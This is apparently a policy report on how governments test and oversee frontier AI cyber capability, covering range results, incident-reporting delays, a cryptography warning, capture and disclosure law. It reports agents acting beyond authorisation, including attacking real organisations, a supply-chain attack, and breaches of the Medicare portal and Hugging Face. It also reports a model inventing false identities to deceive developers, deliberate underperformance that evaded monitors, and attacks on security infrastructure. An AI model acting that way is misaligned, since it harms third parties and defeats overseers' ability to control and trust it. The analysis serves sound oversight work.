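| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May |
| GPT-5.5 (possibly the Cyber version) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May |
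| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted | December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December |

A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so a cautious reader can take 78 percent as the lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra under the same conditions. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the limit is 76 percent. The range results therefore don't show which model succeeds more often, but they do show differences in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

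GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The models' methods surprised the testers as much as their score did. Both versions of Astra formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Officials should be wary of estimating a new model's ability from its predecessor's, since even specialists who test these models all year got this prediction wrong.

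However, the range's router was misconfigured, so the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute describes this as "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models still had to get from there to the administrator's password, but the result provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

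### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A real security team might have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours and disconnected the computer it was using.

Some technical conditions also helped the attacker. The testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on their simulated machines. The goal was to obtain a login secret, so this may have helped a good deal. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

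Other omissions could bias the result in either direction. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. An attacker on a real network has more to search through but also more mistakes to find. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker, who might steer them away from dead ends.

The NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the test results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that they provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

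Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. This is a judgement about how weak those networks are, which Zero Energy could not have measured. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch exposed systems within hours rather than days.

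He also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months. That forecast is less certain than the test result. In July AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, but it cautioned that the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

### Do other testers agree?

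The American institute, CAISI, has published much less about models' hacking ability than UK AISI, so it offers only a limited check on UK AISI's findings. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Because the two institutes worked together, neither independently confirmed the other's conclusion.

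CAISI has also tested how well an AI product resists attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that OpenAI's defences made them useless to an attacker. But when the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computers that the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites.

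The private company Irregular tested two of the same models as AISI, and its results allow a better comparison. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). On a set of longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 percent and Sol's was 27 percent. Irregular and AISI both found Astra much better than Sol, but in AISI's test, Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. Zero Energy has a single goal, so a model that nearly reached it would score the same as one that got nowhere near it.

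Irregular also tested the models' ability to evade detection, which Zero Energy did not. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on these tasks and Sol scored 51 percent. If that holds more widely, the new model is much better at breaking in but no better at hiding, which makes Haigh's caution about security teams more important. A fast attacker may not need to hide for long, though, and Diario TI reports that Haigh also said detection helps only if defenders react in time.

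The evaluators seem to disagree about well-protected targets. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and OpenAI says that in tests its experts led, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "hardened" means. Irregular used commercial products in their real configurations, with some exceptions, such as a browser whose protective sandbox it had disabled. AISI built a network with strong controls but left Credential Guard off and accidentally let the models start inside the network. OpenAI's experts may also have had better tools or chosen a target that suited the model. An official who reads that a model "can compromise hardened systems" should ask which protections were running.

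Difficulty ratings are unreliable too. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" ones and only 30 percent of the "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A challenge's difficulty for people is evidently an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model, and AISI had the same trouble predicting how long Zero Energy would last.

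Irregular is not fully independent of OpenAI either. It worked with the company on the evaluation and thanks it for its commitment to testing. Government and private testers can catch each other's mistakes in design and scoring. But if OpenAI had given both evaluators an unrepresentative version of Astra, they could have agreed with each other and both been wrong.

### Testing compared with participation

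An institute sets every model the same problem on a cyber range, so it can tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. A member of a security programme instead runs a model on its own systems and learns where they are weak.

AISI has both tested models on The Last Ones and used them to check its own systems. In the summer of 2026 its staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a trial version of its research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. AISI could not have located those problems from a model's score on The Last Ones, nor could it have learned from a list of repaired settings that a model could take over a well-protected network.

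DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) gives the limits of artificial tests as a reason for trying frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. The router mistake in Zero Energy also supports this. AISI's review had missed the mistake, but the models found and used it, which made the test score harder to interpret. Finding a mistake like this on a real government network would be valuable to its defenders.

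| | Testing by an institute | Participation in a security programme |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The model's general ability | The model's effect on particular systems |
| What officials can compare | One model with another | One system with another |
| Safeguards | Off, if the developer agrees | Looser than the public version's |
| Decision it helps with | How strongly to warn the whole country | What to repair first |
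| What it misses | The state of real networks and their defenders | How far the model could go in a full attack |

A government can manage with only one of these, but it will have to guess at the other. Because the institute had measured the models, Haigh could tell every British organisation to reassess its risks, but he could not tell a particular water company that it was vulnerable. South Korea's KISA could in principle do that for the systems it scans, but it would have to rely on AISI or Anthropic for much of what it knew about a model's overall strength.

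Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the institute took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on), and has since strengthened its test environment. A government that sets up its own testing body therefore needs expertise in containing models as well as testing them.

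### What the developer still controls

The developer chooses which version of a model the testers get. The April score for Mythos Preview was out of date by May. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, as it told The Guardian, according to Thesis9. Differences between the tested and released versions matter less when the test measures maximum ability than when it assesses the public product, but officials still need to know which version a score applies to.

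The developer also decides how long the testers have. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI published its technical description of the model on 17 November. The median run took over 15 hours, so AISI could fit twelve runs into four days only by doing several at once. If the model had been as slow as GPT-6 Astra, there would have been time for about two consecutive runs.

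The institute also needs the developer's help to remove a closed model's safeguards, and the developer may influence the security conditions for testing. In August OpenAI said that it would give its outside testing partners recommended controls for running higher-risk evaluations. That seems sensible after the incident at AISI, but a company could make such controls so burdensome that few testers could meet them.

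Testers have an advantage because they control the questions and can write new ones. When Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a published test of exploit-writing, OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data and built a new set from 20 recent flaws. Zero Energy was new when the models first attempted it, so its answers could not have been in their training data.

### Does AISI's record prove that voluntary access is enough?

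OpenAI calls its agreements with AISI and CAISI voluntary and says they have led to practical improvements in security. AISI's results in 2026 strengthen the argument for relying on such agreements. The institute received models before release, tested some of them without their safeguards, and published findings that the models were more dangerous than it had expected.

Government testing has also contradicted a developer. On 1 September OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date. In a simulated evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56 percent of trials, and Astra had never done so. AISI had also tested Astra before its release, using different simulations. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. For example, it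 invented false identities to deceive software developers. Both results may be correct, because the two teams gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, but an official who had read only OpenAI's result would have been too reassured.

So voluntary access can produce valuable and unwelcome information. AISI's record cannot show whether such access is sufficient, because it includes only cases in which a developer agreed. OpenAI had already placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, and Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. Neither company was trying to hide a powerful model. The record does not show what would happen if a developer expected a test to contradict its public claims or delay a profitable launch. If the developer refused, outsiders might not find out.

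Coverage is also incomplete, because all three models in the December results came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy later, but until then these tests can't show whether Anthropic's or Google's best model is more or less capable than Astra. AISI published its findings about Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model launched, and the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched. The government may have known earlier, but the companies that had to defend themselves did not learn the details until the models were already in use.

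Britain's early access to Mythos Preview was also exceptional, so it is weak evidence of what a government with a newer or weaker institute could get by asking. Other governments also cannot choose what AISI tests or when.

A government can test open-weight models without any developer's consent. But by AISI's July estimate, it would be studying abilities that the best closed models had reached four to seven months earlier.

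## How can dependence on the companies mislead a government?

A government that wants to study a closed model depends on the developer for access, and usually for news of accidents too. This can mislead officials even if nobody lies to them. The developer can publish only the results it chooses, report an accident months after it happened, or inform one government and not another. Officials who work closely with a company may also come to share its view of the risk over time.

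### Choosing which results to show

Suppose a model completes a practice attack in 30 percent of runs. In a batch of ten runs, it has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least five times. If the developer runs five batches and publishes only the best, it has a 56 percent chance of reporting at least five successes out of ten. If the developer wants the model to look harmless and publishes only the worst batch, it has about a 55 percent chance of reporting one success or none. Both reports would be true, and an official who checked the published runs would find nothing wrong with them, so she would also have to ask how many other runs there had been.

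Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, said that Anthropic's April announcement about Claude Mythos Preview described the model's performance in vague terms without presenting clear evidence. She thought this might be a strategy for attracting investment, and that the model's real abilities were still unproven. ZDNet Korea reported her remarks within a week of the announcement.

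The evidence that Mythos was dangerous was weak at that point. A senior vice-president at Cisco told ZDNet Korea that it was clearly a powerful model, but Cisco was one of Anthropic's launch partners. US officials called the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs the day after Anthropic's announcement, when they had little else to go on. Observers who took the meeting as a sign that the danger was real were therefore relying mostly on the announcement itself.

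Later evidence answers part of Khlaaf's criticism. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic supplied the model, but UK AISI chose the test, so the result is good evidence that the model was a real advance.

The claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws has held up less well. In April Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with 89 percent of the severity ratings they checked, but by late May reviewers had upheld only 62 percent of the model's high and critical ratings for open-source flaws. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the first now looks optimistic. If reviewers upheld the same share of the remaining ratings, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws flagged by then would be high or critical, so "thousands" would still be correct. However, the reviewers were Anthropic's own staff and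 firms working with it, so the check was not independent.

No test can show whether Anthropic made its claims to attract investors, because true claims can attract them too. Khlaaf was right that the public evidence in early April was thin, but an official who concluded from this that the model was ordinary would have been proved wrong within days.

Companies' forecasts are harder to check than their claims about existing models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", as Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, or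 how the botnet would survive and escape the police. If Amodei had set out those steps, testers could have tried some of them on a cyber range.

Some disputes also continue because a company keeps secret the facts that would settle them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's best models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres. Tait's argument makes copies on home computers very unlikely, but it does not rule out a copy on rented or hijacked machines in another data centre. Whether a model could copy itself there depends largely on how much memory and computing power it needs, which Anthropic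 knows.

The companies have published results that embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. Disclosures like this make it hard to believe that the companies publish only what flatters them, but an official can't learn from them what else a company has found.

### Accidents that governments hear about late

In 2026 AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, broke out onto the open internet. The table covers three cases with at least two important dates known. One involves the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A dash marks a missing date.

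| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Government learned of it | Public learned of it | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | — | 84 days from entry to government notice |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 7 days from the end of the attack until OpenAI traced it |
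| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | — | — | 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the first breach to publication |

The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from Fortune's coverage. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The delay is a range because Anthropic dated the earliest breach only to April.

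In the Medicare case, OpenAI took longer to notice the intrusion than to report it. The Australian government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI noticed it at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. A promise of immediate notice could have shortened only the second delay.

Better monitoring could have saved more. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what their agents do, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this reduces speed and capability to some extent. The portal's own records might also have revealed the intrusion in June. A government that waits for the developer to report an intrusion depends on the developer to notice it first.

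Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August, 37 days after making that connection. Officials who read the news therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, though they could not yet have known that the attackers were AI agents from a test.

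#### Would members have heard sooner?

Joining one developer's programme may not bring a government earlier notice of intrusions by another developer's agents. Australia's government had gained access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing only weeks before the Medicare intrusion, but the agent involved belonged to OpenAI, and Anthropic had no reason to know what it was doing. A government would have to join the programme of every developer whose agents might reach its systems, and even then the published terms do not commit developers to telling members about accidents.

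A promise Anthropic made to the US government in June, to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, comes closer. But in the three cases in the table, the developers' own agents did things they weren't meant to do, and nobody bypassed a safeguard to commit a crime. It is unclear whether the promise covers such cases.

Membership could still help informally. A company that already works with an agency's security staff knows whom to call, and may call sooner. An agency that has experience with the model may also understand the call better. These are reasonable guesses, but the incidents include no example of either.

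Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded publicly on 5 August to the incidents arising from AI evaluations, according to the list of recent announcements published with one of its later statements. That was six days after Anthropic's disclosure, but the agency may have known about the incidents privately for some time.

Developers can fairly reply that they need time to investigate. A company that reported every suspicious log entry would send agencies many false alarms, and early accounts of attacks are often wrong. These are better reasons to delay a public report than a warning to the victim. OpenAI could have told the Australian government that an agent might have entered the portal and let the portal's operators check their own records.

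### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 America's NSA, CISA and Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use today. The three bodies did not name the affected systems, and allied governments had to respond the next day.

Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both, so the American standards body NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics, including problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments had planned to take years to adopt these standards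 because nobody has yet built a quantum computer that powerful.

The warning meant that AI might weaken the older methods before quantum computers did. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies wrote in the joint statement of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries part of a "significant threat" and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to upgrade immediately. Both messages can be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but they left even specialists unsure how worried to be.

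Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that an unreleased model had found. Many readers assumed that the agencies meant this work, but Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes an American official, via the Wall Street Journal, saying that they did not. In their own statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had "promptly reported" them to the US government, but the companies gave no dates.

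The NSA's guidance would have given a foreign agency few clues about the discoveries. The NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. But the US government had never approved those methods for its national security systems, so their inclusion does not mean that anyone had broken them. The NSA also suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. This might mean that the discoveries mainly threaten shorter keys, or it might be ordinary caution.

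#### What the allies knew

Some American companies knew more than the public did. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal," and said he could not yet give all the details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times and other outlets, reports that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also had briefings and that the companies asked the government for more detail.

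Britain seems to have known something too. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He would not give specifics. The agencies' joint statement did not vouch for the mathematics as he did, so his agency had probably seen the findings or spoken to someone who had. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, presented his advice as a response to "yesterday's advisory from our US counterparts". Neither man said when Britain had first heard of the discovery.

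Germany's BSI appears to have known less. Deutschlandfunk's *Computersicherheit* (2026) reports that the agency cited recent publications by AI companies and American security agencies as the reason for its own call to upgrade. Presse Augsburg's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* reports the agency's view that AI might produce results, public or not, that endangered encryption. The BSI described this as a possibility on 3 December, a day after the Americans had announced it as fact. It may have known more and been unable to admit it, but nothing in its public statement required inside information.

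OpenAI lists Germany's national cyber agency, the BSI, among the foreign bodies with access to its cyber models. If the BSI was relying on press releases, that access had not kept it well informed, which is unsurprising because the discoveries came from unreleased models. Britain's better information may have come from its testing institute or its close intelligence ties with the United States, but is unlikely to have come from a security programme.

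The December statement came only from American agencies, unlike an earlier warning. On 22 June the NSA had published a joint statement on AI and cyber risk by the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When Anthropic and OpenAI said whom they had told, they mentioned only the US government. The allies may have been warned privately, but nobody has said so publicly.

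#### Why the missing details matter

The details matter even if no attacker can use the weaknesses yet, because an intelligence service can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a method. Consider a ministry that must keep its messages secret for ten years and plans to finish upgrading its encryption at the start of 2031. The last messages it sends under the old encryption will need protection until the end of 2040. If it finished by the middle of 2027, that date would be the middle of 2037. Each month the ministry delays the upgrade adds another month of messages that an adversary may be able to read later.

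Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, have brought their own upgrades forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for completing the upgrade. Whitehouse called this timetable "sufficient", though he encouraged anyone who could move faster to do so. He also said post-quantum methods already protect 70 percent of British internet traffic.

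Two young technology companies can replace their systems much faster than a health service can, and they are obvious targets for foreign spies, so the gap between those dates does not prove that Britain is too slow. But an official in a country that has not seen the details of what the companies found cannot tell how much of their hurry comes from those findings and how much from their circumstances.

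The agencies were justified in keeping the details from the public. Naming the weak methods would have told every attacker where to look, and the recommended remedy is the same whichever method is weak. By telling the American authorities, Anthropic and OpenAI also did what most people would want of an American company that found a threat to national security. The case for keeping the details from the cyber security agency of a close ally is less convincing, because that agency has to decide which of its thousands of systems to upgrade first.

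The US government may also want more control over such research. The New York Times reported that, some weeks before the announcement, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed this when Faisal wrote. If the report is right, other governments will depend on the US government as well as the companies for news of the next discovery. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has reasons to withhold such news as well as to share it.

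Vague warnings also did harm at home. Rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, an open problem with large implications for encryption, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. On 5 December the government and the two companies issued coordinated statements to calm the public. "People don't need to hoard food," an American official said, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

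### When officials adopt the company's view

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a public authority to adopt the interests or outlook of the industry it oversees. The best-known account, the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Later researchers looked at gentler forms of influence. James Kwak (2013), writing on the financial crisis, used the term "cultural capture" to describe how regulators who admire an industry's people, identify with them or meet them constantly can come to share its assumptions, even if no one offers them a bribe or a job.

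Security programmes allow this kind of influence in several ways. For example, an agency with few specialists may let a developer's engineers help run its tests, as Anthropic offered to do for the US government after the June dispute. The engineers know the model best, so they will probably get better results from it. They will also help decide which tests are fair and when a poor result justifies another attempt.

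Free or discounted use also gives an agency's head a reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer, even if the developer never mentions the subject. At the original Glasswing prices, an agency that sent a model 10 billion tokens a month and received 1 billion back would owe $375,000 a month if the developer's credits didn't cover the bill. The pressure grows when staff have learned one company's tools and built their routines around them, because changing supplier then takes time as well as money.

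A programme also encourages a government to see the problem as the programme defines it. Glasswing treats AI cyber risk as a set of flaws for defenders to find and repair. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by a writer who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, argues that this is too narrow because the public is worried about how much a handful of companies can decide for everyone else. An agency that counts repaired flaws may come to judge a developer by how many it helps repair, and so give less thought to whether the developer should have built such a capable model or who else can use it.

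The same essay warns that a badly designed successor to Glasswing could become a cartel, with competitors seeking licences that the leading companies would rather withhold, a concern close to Stigler's. The writer considers self-regulation more credible when it has independent expert assessment, a real disadvantage for companies that stay out, wide participation, and backing from regulators, insurers or courts. When he wrote, Anthropic led Glasswing, OpenAI was outside it, and the programme had no power to block a model's release. A government that joined such a programme would give it some public authority without gaining any control over it.

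These are all opportunities for influence, but they don't show that anyone has used them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that critics often allege capture on slight evidence. They ask critics to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about.

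The December warning is the clearest case of companies shaping what a government told the public. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted closely with officials on "what to disclose and when". According to The Paypers, the agencies worked with the technology companies involved to reach the conclusion that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The companies that had found the weaknesses therefore helped judge how serious those weaknesses were.

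This documented influence over the process does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that the assessment was too mild or that the companies wanted it to be. The companies say they stressed the need to move quickly as well as responsibly. The NCSC agreed with the assessment, although its agreement adds little if it relied on the American analysis. The agencies also had good reason to consult the companies, since no one else understood the findings as well.

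Other events of 2026 are evidence against capture. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June over the company's objections. The NSA reportedly asked both leading developers to stop a line of research. UK AISI depends on OpenAI for access but still published results that contradicted the company's reassuring account of Astra.

The US government also has its own reasons to favour these companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's task force on advanced AI, called cooperation with them "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". An official who believes this may treat a developer leniently without any encouragement from the industry. Foreign governments that rely on American assessments should allow for this possible leniency as well as for the companies' influence.

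### Warnings that cost the companies something

Developers have also warned governments early when saying nothing would have been easier. Anthropic gave up revenue from its best model by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale. Both companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses while their models were still unreleased, and as far as is publicly known, no outsider had found the flaws or was about to expose them.

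Anthropic's lattice paper is a smaller example. Before publication, the company shared its results with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, and it said plainly that they had no practical consequences for today's systems. Some security experts still criticised the company for causing alarm over such a theoretical result. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have chosen a more impressive one.

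A sceptic could see a commercial motive in the companies' decision to report the weaknesses, because a company's warning advertises the power of its models, and shares in cyber security firms rose during the week of the encryption scare. But the companies also took a risk, because a frightened government might restrict their research. According to the New York Times report, the NSA asked them to restrict it.

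The cryptographic warning was also easier to check than the claims about Mythos Preview in April. The NSA employs many mathematicians, who can test an argument about a weakness in a cipher without access to the model that found it. They would soon catch a company that exaggerated. But they could do this only because they had the findings. On the public evidence, the American government had them, the British government may have had them, and the German government had only what was published.

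## Can governments require developers to disclose?

Some governments can. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a powerful AI model, test the model and fine a developer that refuses. California can fine a developer that fails to report certain accidents. The US federal government mostly asks developers to disclose, although its export order of June 2026 showed that it can also compel them. South Korea has a law with very small fines, and Britain has no comparable law.

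But legislators wrote most of these rules with released models or mass casualties in mind. A model that breaks into someone's computers during a company's own tests, as several did in 2026, can fall outside them.

### What the US government asks for

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, which would be organisations like the members of Project Glasswing.

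Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. The full period would give testers about the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and it sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. The government will not see a model that a company uses only internally unless the company offers it.

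The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking benchmark would soon turn up in training data. But an official abroad who hears nothing about a new model can't tell whether it fell below the threshold or its developer declined to take part.

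The same order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, also voluntary, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. This could help governments learn what flaws a model has found in their country's software, which the disclosure laws barely cover.

#### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the American testing institute, has agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

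These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies can take part, on classified premises if necessary. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements therefore give CAISI access to models that exist only inside a company, at least when the company chooses to submit them. NIST's announcement mentions no deadline for submitting a model and no penalty for withholding one.

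Five companies had agreements by then, and Meta was not among them. It did sign the White House accord in September.

#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an outside auditor will check whether the controls work.

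The accord covers models in training, so it extends to unreleased ones. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the published commitments requires anyone to report to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits and officials still be unable to compare them. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might one day make sense.

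### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice could arrive before training ends.

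Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, reduce the risks and protect the models against theft. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice does. Companies that sign the code agree to send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days if there has been a serious cyber security breach, ten days if someone has died and fifteen days if there has been other serious harm. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

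The Commission can act before an incident occurs. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information, including the results of a company's own safety tests. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the interface that customers use or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

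Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses such a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

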